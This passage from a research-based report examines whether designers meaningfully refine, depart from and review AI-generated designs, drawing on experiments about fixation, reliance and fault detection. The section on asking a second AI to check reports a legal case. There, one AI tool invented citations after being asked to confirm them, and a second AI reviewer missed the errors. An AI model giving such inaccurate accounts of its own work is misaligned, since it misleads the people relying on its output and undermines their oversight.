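The users in this study were beginners, and practice can make a large difference. By 2026, Chahid and colleagues had edited their generated satellite chassis and rechecked it. A log of Starostina and colleagues' stent experiment would also contain many refinements, but the agent made all of them.

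### When a better tool makes refining easier

Some designers may accept a result because changing it is too much trouble. Before building GenTune, Wang and colleagues interviewed and observed ten designers, half of them students, who already used image models. Many let a language model expand a short request into a long prompt, then couldn't find the words that controlled what they wanted to change. When they regenerated one region, it often had the wrong lighting or style. One professional said clients now expect high-quality revisions daily, when they used to wait several days.

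One of these designers said it was usually faster to edit the image in Photoshop, and another would rather have started over. They didn't describe giving up and accepting the picture. A clumsy refinement feature may lead designers to do the work in another program, where the image tool's log doesn't record it. The log then can't be used to distinguish a picture that someone spent three hours repainting from one that went out unchanged.

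Three experiments compared an easier way of refining with a harder one. In the first, Wang and colleagues asked 20 designers, 15 of them professionals, to refine generated scenes. Each designer worked once with GenTune and once with a version that lacked its main features. The designers had client-style instructions to make four changes to each scene and could try each change at most twice.

Park, George and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations*, asked 17 professionals and 13 students to alter generated pictures in three ways: by typing, by drawing marks such as arrows with a pen, and by using either method or both. The seven required changes included adding an object, moving one and turning one to face another way.

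In the third experiment, reported in *REFINE*, Shin, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 12 professionals and students 25 minutes to improve a mock-up of a banking or travel app, using findings from research papers. REFINE is an add-on for the design program Figma that finds relevant papers and shows on the mock-up what a suggested change would look like. In the comparison condition, participants searched for papers themselves.

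| Measure | Harder method | Easier method |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to make four changes (Wang and colleagues) | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Time to make four changes (Wang and colleagues) | 12.5 minutes | 9.2 minutes |
| Time to specify a change of direction, typing or pen (Park and colleagues) | 30.3 seconds | 16.9 seconds |
| Time before the first edit (Shin and colleagues) | 13 min 8 s | 5 min 23 s |
| Edits in 25 minutes (Shin and colleagues) | 2.4 | 5.5 |

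GenTune reduced the number of attempts but hardly changed the time per attempt, which was about 1.8 minutes without its main features and 1.7 with them. Designers therefore finished sooner mainly because fewer attempts went wrong. This makes the number of attempts a misleading measure of engagement here, because the drop could be mistaken for less effort. The instructions fixed the number of changes, so the experiment couldn't show whether designers would choose to make more.

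In Park and colleagues' main task, the pen roughly halved the time people needed to specify a new direction for an object, but it made no significant difference to the time for adding objects, reshaping them or changing patterns. Timing ran only from the first mark or keystroke to pressing the submit button. For most changes, participants then waited another 10 to 15 seconds for the model, about as long as the pen had saved them. They also used a mouse to mark the region when typing and a stylus when drawing, so the equipment may explain part of the difference.

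The REFINE experiment was the only one in which designers decided how many changes to make, and they made more than twice as many with the add-on. Most of that increase came from starting earlier, which left them about 65% more time for editing. They also edited faster, making a change roughly every 3.6 minutes instead of every 4.9. The mock-ups were ready-made templates rather than AI output, so designers were not deciding whether to accept a generated design. The result shows that designers edit more when they spend less time looking for ideas, which makes it plausible that they would refine generated designs more if refining were easier.

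Even the extra edits are ambiguous, because many began as suggestions from REFINE, and a designer who adds a suggested button has edited the mock-up by accepting an output. Shin and colleagues report that designers filtered and adapted the suggestions. One took up a suggestion to add a "Past Trips" section to the travel app's home screen, but put the section on a different screen and built it from other components. The suggestions also tended to add elements rather than remove them, and no participant objected.

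All three teams tested their own prototypes. Participants could tell which version was new, and many of the favourable results are ratings the participants gave. Nine of the 20 people in the GenTune experiment had already helped Wang and colleagues identify the problems it was meant to solve, and all three designers in the studios were returning participants. Wang and colleagues suggest that outside experts should judge the refined images in future, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure image quality. Both studios kept using GenTune and had made more than 40 scenes with it, which is somewhat reassuring. An independent comparison with current image editors would still be better evidence, since those editors have changed considerably since early 2025.

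### What designers report

In interviews, designers can explain why they refine generated results. For *Observations on the Implications of Generative Design Tools on Design Process*, Saadi and Yang (2023) interviewed six graduate students and industry designers who regularly used optimisers, but didn't watch them work on projects. All six considered appearance and adjusted the inputs or edited the result to influence it. One cut a generated shape in half, mirrored it to make it symmetrical and fed it back in as the starting shape. The next result was more complex than the original, and the designer preferred it.

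Another interviewee described giving pieces sharper edges and more bulk because it made them look stronger, "even if it's not". This careful refinement is meant to give the client confidence and doesn't make the pieces safer. A third said it didn't matter that a generated part looked cluttered, because a cover would hide it. Designers may therefore accept more in places nobody will see, and in a load-bearing part those may be where a closer look is most useful.

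Experienced users sometimes studied the optimised shape to learn where material was needed, then designed a part by hand instead of refining or accepting the generated one. Although they did not deliver the generated file, it influenced the product more than many files that designers lightly edit and deliver.

Surveys reach more people but ask cruder questions. *AI Tools Adoption across the Double Diamond Workflow* (2026) covers which AI tools designers use at each phase of a project, and notes that little is known about how much designers use AI, as opposed to whether they use it. *AI Tool Adoption and Loyalty among Product, Industrial, and UX/UI Designers* (2026) surveyed 119 product designers, 119 industrial designers and 99 UX/UI designers. The percentages for the UX/UI designers imply about 170 mentions of AI tools in the first phase of a project and about 83 in the last. This fits other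 evidence that generative tools are most useful early on. But the counts don't show whether an interface designer who named Figma's AI feature accepted every screen it produced or redrew them all.

Accepting a generated result unchanged is less serious in a sketch than in a finished product. The game developers in Ternar and colleagues' review valued generated material for quick prototypes, but fitting it into the game often took up the time they had saved. In one classroom exercise with a tight specification, editing by hand was faster than using the generator. If a study counts mood boards and final artwork together, the same studio could look careless or meticulous depending on how many mood boards it made.

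Who uses the tool also matters. The three experiments included both students and professionals, and a student refining a picture for a gift card doesn't risk losing a client. Design tools are now also available to people who aren't designers. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) reports that most of the product designers in its experiment had used Figma's AI features, while most of the product managers had not. If managers start generating screens themselves, a company's overall acceptance rate could rise without any designer becoming less careful.

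### What a count of prompts or edits misses

Software may write most of a long prompt. The tool in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) shows users pictures and asks them to choose between answers. In one session, six rounds of this turned a request of about 20 words into a prompt of 160. Users rarely edited the list of requirements by hand. They added preferences with each answer, but the software chose the questions and the wording.

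Few rounds of refinement don't necessarily mean that a designer wasn't paying attention. In *POET* (2025), people reached satisfying images in fewer rounds with a tool that varied its outputs more. The first result may also be good. *Usable but Conventional* (2026) tested interface prototypes made by people and by AI, and found AI-generated ones among both the best and the worst. A designer who leaves one of the best alone and rebuilds one of the worst is exercising good judgement, while changing both equally may only be an attempt to look busy.

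The layout of a tool also affects how people work, so the same person can appear to refine results in one program and select from them in another. In *PromptMap*, Adamkiewicz, Woźniak and colleagues (2025) observed that participants without examples kept making small changes to their prompts. When the software showed them example images and prompts, they browsed those first and refined their own prompts later.

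Some edits matter much more than others. Rounding forty corners of the truck bracket takes forty edits and barely changes its strength, while adding the missing braking load means typing one number and may lead the optimiser to return a different bracket. If the log compares only the final file with the last output, it counts the rounded corners as refinement and omits the new load. Some inputs also repeat earlier ones. In Park and colleagues' experiment, several participants typed an instruction they had already drawn, in case the software had misunderstood the drawing.

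If an experiment requires designers to refine generated results, it can't show how often they would choose to. *GUIDE* (2026) gave 12 interface practitioners eight generated screens at a time, and six minutes to choose one and modify it. Participants who followed the instructions therefore refined a screen even if they would have been happy to use it as it was.

The people who provide evidence about refinement aren't typical of those who use generative tools. Jason Allen's 624 prompts are famous because he won a prize and went to court. Artists who publish their process usually have a substantial one to describe, and designers who volunteer for a two-hour study of refinement probably care about it. People who accept the first image have less to document and may be less willing to share it. Ternar and colleagues cite a count in which at least 7% of games on the online store Steam disclosed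 using AI for content, up from 1% a year earlier. They think the real share is higher because disclosure is inconsistent. Studios that used generated artwork unchanged may be especially reluctant to mention it, and those that do disclose AI use needn't report how much they altered the results.

### Records that would settle the question

A better study would randomly sample commercial projects at firms that hadn't volunteered because of an interest in AI. For each generated design, it would keep the first output, every later version (including those made in other programs) and the file the client received. It would also include abandoned designs, because leaving out the outputs that designers rejected outright would make acceptance look more common than it is.

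Researchers would also need to know who asked for each change, and a short note made at the time would be enough to record this. If the ferry company's designer thickens the hull line after noticing that it disappears on a ticket, the designer has exercised judgement. If the client noticed instead, the problem was still caught, but not through the designer's oversight. Independent judges could then rate the first outputs without knowing which ones the designers had changed. If designers mostly changed the poor ones and left the good ones alone, a low rate of refinement would not be a concern.

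An experiment could test whether designers accept generated results because editing them is difficult. It would give professional designers the same generated designs and randomly assign each designer an easy or a clumsy editing tool. The designers would need to be free to deliver a design immediately, unchanged, for the same fee as an edited one. Some of the designs should contain faults serious enough that a client would reject them. If designers with the clumsy tool delivered more of those faults, a firm could improve its oversight just by buying better editing software.

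A further test could separate refinement from luck. Suppose a designer wrote five prompts, saw 20 images and delivered one from the last set. Researchers could run the first prompt five times, have another designer pick the best of those 20 images, and ask judges to compare the two chosen images against the brief. If the judges had no preference over many such pairs, rewording the prompt would have added little beyond more images to choose from. For the bracket, researchers could test the optimiser's first result and the released part against an independent list of loads to see whether the engineer's changes made the part stronger or only smoother.

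## Whether designers' changes depart from what the tool proposed

A designer can edit a generated logo many times and still deliver the idea the tool proposed. Suppose the ferry company's designer starts from an image of a white hull above a curling wave, redraws every line, changes the blue to green and replaces the lettering. The log would record an afternoon of careful refinement, but the logo would still be a hull above a wave, and the designer may never have considered a lighthouse, a rope or a plain letter. Research on design fixation helps show how much of a finished design comes from the first thing its designer saw.

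### Measuring fixation

In classic experiments published in 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith set design problems, such as a bicycle rack for a car, and showed half the participants a picture of one solution. Both groups produced a similar number of designs, but those who had seen the picture repeated more of its features. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* notes that this happened with all four problems, and that experienced designers also repeated features, even flawed ones. Harvard Design Magazine's *Fixation by Design* points out that people copied the flaws even when they knew about them. According to *Idea fixation in design*, the participants were senior mechanical engineering students, except in one experiment with professional engineers.

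Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, applied the same method to image generators. They asked 60 people to sketch as many avatars for a chatbot as they could in 20 minutes, after showing everyone an example robot with 14 notable features. Two raters, who didn't know what help each person had received, counted the repeated features and sorted all 277 sketches into 83 groups of similar ideas. This gave four measures:

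| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixation | Features shared with the example ÷ features in the example | A sketch with 7 of the robot's 14 features scores 0.50 |
| Number | Sketches made in the time allowed | 5 |
| Variety | (Groups the person's sketches fall into − 1) ÷ (all groups − 1) | Sketches in 4 of the 83 groups score 3/82, or 0.04 |
| Originality | 1 − (other people with a sketch in the same group ÷ all other people) | A sketch whose group includes 6 of the other 59 people scores 0.90 |

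### Sketching with an image generator

Twenty of the 60 people worked without help, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney as it was in May 2023. All had some experience of visual design, and many were students. When the researchers' estimates are converted into feature counts, a typical sketch contained about 3.3 of the robot's 14 features when made without help, 4.6 with Google Images and 4.9 with Midjourney.

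The experiment is good evidence that looking at pictures increases fixation. It is very weak evidence that generated pictures increase it more than searched ones, because the uncertainty ranges for the two tools overlap almost completely. People with Midjourney also scored about 3 points out of 100 lower for originality than people without help. They probably drew fewer sketches of fewer kinds, but those differences were less certain, and the Google Images group did worse on both measures.

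Many people drew on the example in their prompts, which averaged 3.5 words. More than half of the prompts mentioned a robot or a chatbot, and 44% of the generated images showed humanoid robots like the example. The next sketch tended to contain more of the example's features when the latest images did (a correlation of 0.56). Some of that correlation may reflect people who wanted a robot, asked for one and drew one.

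One participant typed "goddess" into Midjourney, got pictures of women's faces and drew three similar faces. These sketches closely follow Midjourney's images, but they get a low fixation score because they look nothing like the robot the researchers used as an example. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this fixation displacement. It matters more than the score for judging oversight, because the score doesn't compare the sketches with the tool's output.

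A design firm could adapt the score by treating the tool's first output as the example. If the generated ferry logo has ten notable features and the delivered logo keeps eight, it scores 0.8. But some features, such as a hull and water, are obvious choices for a ferry logo, so designers who had seen only the brief might draw four of the ten anyway. Subtracting that 0.4 from 0.8 leaves 0.4, which is a better estimate of the tool's influence than 0.8.

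A high score can be a good sign for an optimised bracket. If the loads are right, the engineer has a sound reason to keep the three arms, and moving one just to differ from the tool's proposal could weaken the part. Fixation does harm when the engineer adds the missing braking load but then patches the old shape without considering whether a different one would now be better.

### A colleague's sketch or an image search

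Defenders of generative tools can reply that designers have always fixated on examples, most of them made by people. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes this effect in design contests, where letting entrants see the leading submissions goes with higher average quality but substantially lower originality than in blind contests. It is therefore unfair to compare designers who use these tools with designers who see no examples, since a working designer would otherwise look at a colleague's sketch or search for pictures.

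In *GenAI and Search Tools in Design Education*, Xia, Qi and Jin (2026) compared Midjourney with image search on Pinterest. They gave 45 industrial design students 160 minutes to design a wooden toy that exercises older people's minds, using Midjourney, Pinterest or no tool. Ten experts, who didn't know which tool each student had used, rated the Midjourney group's designs the most original but the least usable and feasible. Students borrowed less literally from Midjourney's images than from Pinterest's. However, the Midjourney group rarely reworked their prompts and relied more on single outputs, which the researchers interpret as settling on an idea too early. Most of the toys drawn without a tool resembled ones already on sale, so working without pictures didn't free students from examples they remembered.

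In *Generative AI–Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 36 students sketched a laboratory building on their own, then revised it using either DALL-E 3 or ArchDaily, an online collection of real buildings. Eight judges' ratings showed no significant overall difference between the two groups. However, agreement among the judges was low and each group had only 18 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

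In *Evaluating the impact of AIGC-Supported design ideation on Designers' cognitive load* (2026), novelty ratings tended to be higher when people looked for ideas with AI than with a fellow designer, and the work felt less mentally demanding. None of these three experiments measured how many features people copied from the tool. The results suggest that designers using AI produce work at least as original as designers using the usual alternatives, but this could be true even if those using AI copy it closely.

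A generated image looks more finished than a colleague's sketch. *Inkspire* (2025), which describes a sketching tool, cites earlier research in which highly finished images caused more fixation than rough sketches.

### When the AI enters the process

The largest experiments here varied the stage at which designers could use AI. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, divided the work into ideation, when designers look for ideas, and implementation, when they develop one into a finished design. Their first experiment involved 192 students, and the second 120 working designers who made an advertisement for a farm product from a low-income area. The designers used Midjourney V6.1 in one stage, both or neither, and three professionals rated their work out of seven. These are the working designers' results compared with those of colleagues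 who had no AI:

| When designers had AI | Novelty after ideation | Further gain in novelty during implementation | Ideation time | Implementation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation only | +2.7 | −1.1 | +12.0 min | −1.0 min |
| Implementation only | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.3 min | +14.6 min |
| Both | +2.6 | −1.0 | +12.6 min | +6.5 min |

Designers who had AI from the start produced ideas that raters found much more novel. The other designers narrowed the gap during implementation, but the AI groups were still about 1.6 points ahead. Designers who got AI only at implementation took nearly 15 minutes longer, and their small gain in novelty could be due to chance. AI also helped students at ideation, though less, and at implementation it helped only those who weren't studying design.

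Hou and colleagues conclude that AI reduces fixation during ideation. The number of ideas tried supports this: working designers with AI tried 3.7 on average, compared with 1.9 without it. But the raters scored the work's novelty, so a designer who submitted a striking Midjourney image unchanged could have scored very well. A finished image may also look more inventive than a quick sketch, which would help explain why the gap narrowed once everyone had finished their designs. The results conflict with those of Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues only if novel work must also be independent of the tool.

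Professional designers who had AI only at the implementation stage made 16.3 revisions on average, compared with 13.0 without AI. The researchers attribute the extra revisions to the designers' attachment to their own methods, which they had to reconcile with the AI's output. The designers could also have been replacing poor suggestions, or just fitting the AI's idea into their own layout.

### Similar designs from different people

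Designs can grow more alike across a profession even if no single designer is fixated. Suppose ten ferry companies each hire a different designer, and all ten designers use the same image model. Each designer seriously considers a lighthouse, a rope and a wave, then chooses the wave. All of them have explored alternatives, but the ten companies still end up with similar designs.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that the ideas of people working with AI were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse than those of people working without it. The effect is large, but it rests on only six estimates and isn't specific to design.

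In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) studied 73 websites that graduate students made, each for a different real business, mostly with Lovable, a program that builds a site from written requests. The grading explicitly rewarded original designs that avoided a generic AI look. Software compared the homepages on a scale where 100 means identical. The average pair scored 23, but the typical site scored 49 against its closest match, and the sites for two IT consultancies scored 86 against each other. By one measure, the 73 sites had as much variety as about 12 entirely different designs. Half of the sites used the typeface Inter.

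The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show how much of this similarity the software caused. The students had also attended the same lectures, and small-business websites have a lot in common anyway. Earlier research found that websites became more alike after 2007, well before these tools existed, partly because developers shared code libraries.

In recordings of nine students, the software filled in whatever they left unspecified, which suggests one way it could influence a design. The students mentioned originality in only 15 of 440 spoken judgements of its work, though this count is provisional because an AI model did the first coding of the recordings. *Design Theater* (2026), which evaluated five tools that generate interfaces, warns that similar designs can come with explanations that present them as tailored to the user. A designer who repeats such an explanation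 may seem to know why a logo has a wave without having decided to include one.

### Loosening the tool's hold

*Exploration vs. Fixation* tests one remedy, a tool that has people explore a grid of loosely related ideas, each with a short description and a small picture, before generating any finished image. Twenty-four people without formal design training made posters with this tool and with ChatGPT. Raters gave the tool's posters 3.22 out of 5 for novelty, against 2.41 for ChatGPT's, and no participant's average novelty score was lower with the tool. Participants explored 2.9 distinct ideas with the tool and 2.0 with ChatGPT, and their sets of posters were more varied (0.48 against 0.36 on a measure of difference between images). Raters did not find the tool's posters significantly more useful.

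The comparison involved several changes at once, so the delay may not explain the whole effect. The software also supplied many of the ideas, so a designer can move away from the first image and still depend on the tool. When people refined an image, they changed at least one of its default settings about 75% of the time, but often by choosing another option the software had listed. Two participants felt they were curating the system's ideas rather than creating their own.

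Asking for deliberately different options works better than repeatedly asking for something bolder. Terwiesch and colleagues found that making the model start from varied, relevant points restored diversity in product ideas about as well as human guidance did. Repeated refinement kept producing the same supposedly novel features, such as an added scent. For the logo, a designer might request one candidate based on the route, another on the company's history and a third on the ship's machinery.

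Working out an idea before turning to AI also seems sensible, but the best evidence for it comes from writing rather than design. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people who received ideas from AI wrote more similar metaphors, while those who used AI to refine their own ideas kept their diversity as a group. Individual writers mostly got higher ratings when AI supplied the ideas, so designers may not want to start with their own, even if doing so is good for the profession. Xiao and colleagues had all their participants sketch first, so their experiment can't show whether sketching first helped.

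*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) reports that people's written ideas became more diverse after a model asked them questions. When the model made suggestions instead, ideas became less diverse in one task but stayed diverse in a product-invention task. In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue more generally for adding "productive friction" to tools that build websites, so that users stop and question the defaults. Their argument is conceptual, with case studies, and doesn't give an effect size.

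### Feeling like the author

Designers who barely changed an output may still feel that they made it. Psychologists distinguish a sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions, from psychological ownership, the feeling that the result is "mine". *Vibe Interventions* (2026) explains that people may claim authorship of generated text that doesn't feel like their own. Someone can also feel in charge of the process but hesitate to call themselves the author. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), eight people who used an experimental creative tool gave average ratings of 4.09 for agency, 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship, where 4 or more counted as high.

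These feelings have some basis in fact. Earlier research cited in *Vibe Interventions* found that people felt more ownership of generated text when they had more influence over it, but that personalising the text alone made no difference. In *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026), participants associated authorship with directing and refining the AI's work and deciding what stayed in the picture, which is close to what substantive judgement requires.

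But designers can feel strongly in control even when the tool has settled most of the design. The students who built websites rated their control at 67 out of 100 on average, and that rating had almost no relation to how distinctive their sites were (r = 0.06, with a plausible range from −0.20 to 0.32). This doesn't prove that the students lacked control, since some might have chosen a conventional layout on purpose. Interfaces can affect the feeling too. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes how getting writers to type longer prompts can make the result feel more like theirs, whether or not the extra words change much.

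Fixation is also often unconscious, so designers can't reliably report it. A designer who chose the wave and redrew it can't know that they would have drawn a lighthouse if they had never seen the wave. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) describes how hard it is for observers, too, to tell a participant's idea from the tool's when people design with AI. A firm could find out more by giving several designers the same ferry brief but different first images. If each designer returns a careful redrawing of their first image, that image determined the idea of the logo, even if the designer strongly feels the idea was their own.

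## Whether reviewers catch faults in generated designs

Even if a tool's first image determined the idea of the ferry logo, a careful reviewer can still discover that it resembles a rival's mark or disappears on a ticket. How much a review achieves depends on two rates. The detection rate, d, is the share of faulty designs that the reviewer rejects. The false-alarm rate, a, is the share of sound designs that the reviewer rejects by mistake. If a share f of the designs is faulty before the review, the share of approved designs that is still faulty is

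f(1 − d) / [f(1 − d) + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

In an example with invented figures, a reviewer receives 1,000 brackets, 100 of them faulty, and wrongly rejects 10% of the 900 sound ones. The reviewer then approves 810 sound brackets, plus any faulty ones they miss.

| Detection rate | Faulty brackets approved | All brackets approved | Share of approved brackets that is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 10.0% |
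| 50% | 50 | 860 | 5.8% |
| 90% | 10 | 820 | 1.2% |

At a detection rate of 10%, the review is nominal, because approved brackets are just as likely to be faulty as unreviewed ones. The reviewer rejected 100 brackets, but rejecting 100 at random would have caught about as many faulty ones. A high detection rate alone doesn't make the review meaningful either. Someone who rejects half of all brackets at random stops 50 of the 100 faulty ones, yet 10% of the approved brackets are still faulty. To do better than random rejection, a reviewer has to reject faulty designs at a higher rate than sound ones.

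### Judging advice of known quality

Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025), in *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, came close to measuring both rates. They showed 90 people, mostly engineering students, 30 pairs of jet-engine brackets from a public design competition. Participants could rotate each bracket, see how it bent under load and compare weight and displacement. In the second of two experiments, they also saw how long each bracket would take to print. A simulated AI recommended the better bracket in 15 pairs, the worse one in six, and an arbitrary one in the nine pairs where the two were about equally good.

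| What participants saw | Bad recommendations rejected (median) | Good recommendations rejected (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and displacement | 83% | 27% |
| The same, plus printing time | 67% | 24% |
| The same, plus printing time and an example as explanation | 83% | 27% |

Based on these medians, a typical participant in the first experiment accepted 11 good recommendations and one bad one. About 8% of accepted recommendations were bad, compared with 29% of those offered (leaving out the equal pairs). Among people who saw printing time but no explanation, about 15% of accepted recommendations were bad. Both results suggest that oversight was more than nominal.

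But participants had to choose one bracket from each pair, so anyone who rejected a good recommendation got the worse bracket. Their final choices were correct about 75% of the time, only slightly better than the AI's 71%. A reviewer in a design office, by contrast, can send a good bracket back for another look, which wastes time but doesn't release a worse part.

The explanation was an example of a similar bracket that the AI would also have recommended. It had no detectable effect on participants' choices, and they split almost evenly on whether it helped them understand the recommendations. Participants who rated their own knowledge of structural mechanics highly were no more accurate than the rest.

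When the two brackets were about equally good, participants in the first experiment followed the arbitrary recommendation 78% of the time. When printing time was also shown, they followed it about as often as expected by chance. They may have used the AI to break ties only until they could use printing time instead. This did no harm here, but an engineer who lets the tool choose between similar designs is no longer making those decisions.

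Some of the participants' errors were probably reasonable disagreements. The researchers' ranking gave every criterion equal weight, but some participants put strength first, which is sensible for a part on a jet engine. The task was also easier than many real reviews because the relevant figures were on the screen. A reviewer who rejects 83% of visibly worse brackets may do much worse when the fault is a load that nobody entered into the tool.

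*Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022) analysed 20 problems from an experiment in which 100 mechanical engineering students tried to improve trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars. For each problem, students chose a change, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right 80% of the time for half the students and 20% for the others. Among students with the poor AI, those less confident in themselves tended to accept more suggestions. With the good AI, confidence had no clear relationship with acceptance.

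Chong and colleagues measured the students' skill from their first choices. Skill was almost uncorrelated with how often students accepted either AI's suggestions (−0.03 and −0.04), but more skilled students finished with better scores when the AI was poor. They may have been better at judging which suggestions to accept, or had better ideas of their own to use instead. Most of the students' first choices made their trusses worse, so the experiment is weak evidence about experts.

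Experience doesn't always prevent over-reliance. *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025), a study of gear design, describes a novice who took the AI's top choice on trust, and an experienced gear designer who did the same and became frustrated when the AI rated every option equally. This evidence comes from only two people, and larger experiments with professionals are scarce. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions in many fields, warns that experiments often use lay people and crowd workers, which limits what the results show about a system's eventual users.

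### Spotting a mistake in the set-up

The best test of something like the missing braking load comes from *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*. Twenty people with mechanical engineering backgrounds, all new to Fusion's generative design feature, used it to design a bracket for a ship's engine. Each person picked three of about 20 generated brackets, and the researchers scored the best of the three.

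The five people who worked without support all entered the loads wrongly. They looked through about 20 results, but none of their brackets passed a structural analysis.

The other 15 had a voice assistant that a person secretly operated. Eleven produced a bracket that passed, but only eight had set up the loads correctly, so three brackets were strong enough despite a faulty set-up. A reviewer who tested only the finished parts would have been right to approve all three, but would not have learned that the same set-up might produce a weak part next time.

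Simple questions from the assistant sometimes helped designers find the mistake. One designer saw that the brackets looked weak but didn't know why. When the assistant asked what might have led the software to those shapes, the designer checked the forces and corrected them. Another question, about assumptions, reminded a designer that a ship's movement would load the bracket sideways, much as braking loads the truck bracket.

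The assistant's questions could also do harm. One designer had a correct set-up but began to doubt it when the assistant asked what would happen if the loads were wrong, and made it worse. Two others kept faulty loads even after the assistant pointed out the problem. The groups were too small to show which kind of support works best, but the gap between 11 of 15 and none of five suggests that a reviewer should question the set-up before looking at the shapes.

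Evidence from software students, rather than users of generative design tools, suggests that people miss errors partly because they didn't do the work themselves. *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) examined 172 occasions on which first-year students reported in journals that they had intervened in an AI's output. About 74% involved output that didn't suit the task, and 17% involved incorrect output. The journals couldn't include errors that students never noticed. A student in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) explained that when AI completes the work, "you don't actually see the issues". Similarly, a reviewer can look at a finished bracket without considering how it attaches to the frame, which someone drawing it by hand would have to think about.

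### Faults in real and test designs

The engineering press widely covered a seat bracket that General Motors made as an experiment in generative design. In *An Engineer's Answer to Generative Design*, a critic calls the bracket obviously fragile and says it could not be made in the quantities required because it depended on 3D printing. The critic accepts that it may have survived crash-test loads, but says that loading it in the reverse direction "would have splintered it". The article gives no calculation or test result to support this. It also says that General Motors presented the bracket as a modelling experiment and never promised to mass-produce it. The bracket is therefore an example of a disputed design, not of a fault that reviewers missed.

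Architects have caught some obvious faults. *When Discourse Stalls* (2025) describes a firm whose generated stairwells had curved landings that violated engineering constraints and balustrades attached to floors that didn't exist. The senior architects dismissed the designs as "unreliable". They were right about those designs, but rejecting everything an AI produces would also reject the sound ones.

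Reviewers who rely on a checklist can miss less obvious faults. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to create CAD models from 12 written descriptions. All 12 models met every requirement on the researchers' list, and 11 passed a check that their geometry formed valid solids. But closer inspection found gaps where parts should have joined, drive components with nothing to hold them in place, and pieces that served no purpose.

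Other faults appear only when someone changes the CAD model. Zou and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra rebuild 11 existing shapes as editable CAD models. Only four produced valid solids and then survived all ten dimension changes the researchers tried. In one model, making a housing deeper filled in its existing holes. An engineer could correctly approve that housing and later release a faulty version after changing only its depth.

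Published cases in which a generated part passed professional review and then failed in use are hard to find. In NSPE's case 24-2, the client noticed the faults in the sealed plans before anyone built from them, and the CROSS reports about a concrete slab and a steel section concern conventional analysis software. The lack of cases is weak evidence that generated parts are safe. Fatigue failures can take years, firms have little reason to publicise them, and an investigator who traces a crack to a missing load may not record which software was used to design the part. Reporting schemes could make such cases easier to count by asking whether a generative tool produced the design.

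### Asking a second AI to check

A firm short of reviewers might ask another AI model to look for faults, but that model can miss them. Kline (2026), in *In re Mitchell*, describes a patent attorney who used one AI tool to draft an argument about the meaning of a patent's terms and a second tool to review it. Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that the attorney, Brian Mitchell, had asked the first tool to confirm that its quotations were verbatim and then to double-check its work. Only two of the 48 citations to the patents' own records were real. Mitchell told the court that the second tool "did not catch these errors" and had made the problem worse.

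*USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* (Nikolaidis, 2026) reports that the US patent office (USPTO) publicly reprimanded Mitchell in an order posted in August. The USPTO had already warned practitioners in its guidance that assuming an AI tool is accurate isn't a reasonable inquiry.

This is one case, and nobody hears about the errors that a second AI catches. It does show that a second opinion is worth less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a share m of the faults, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

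m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss half the faults and their misses are unrelated, 25% of the faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, 40% get past both, and with a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches no faults that the first missed.

Running the same model again is the least independent check. *Integrating Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis* (2025) reports that a model kept making similar mistakes over several runs, even though its instructions explained how to avoid them. In Zou and colleagues' tests, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, checked and revised its own designs, but the revisions introduced new errors while correcting others.

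Defenders of automated review can reply that simulations and rule checkers fail for different reasons than language models do. A confident description of the bracket, for example, does not change the stresses a finite element program calculates. An ordinary text search for each of Mitchell's quotations would have exposed the invented ones. *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) supports this approach. A language model's structural analyses became much more reliable when the model wrote code for a computer to run.

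*FLOORA* (2026) describes a floor plan generator and evaluates its plans with both kinds of check. A plan succeeds on the computed checks only if it passes every one. A separate AI judge compares plans for qualities that are harder to compute, such as how usable the rooms are. Over 10,000 pairs, the judge's choices matched architects' preferences 77.5% of the time. Guessing would match about 50%, so the judge is useful for ranking plans, but its choices differ from the architects' too often for it to replace them. The match rate also doesn't show how often the judge would detect a missing fire exit.

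A simulation that reuses the optimiser's list of loads will also leave out braking. A language model might do better because it can draw on a great deal of text about trucks. The engineer could ask it for missing loads, decide which ones apply, and leave the stress calculation to the solver.

### When faults become rare

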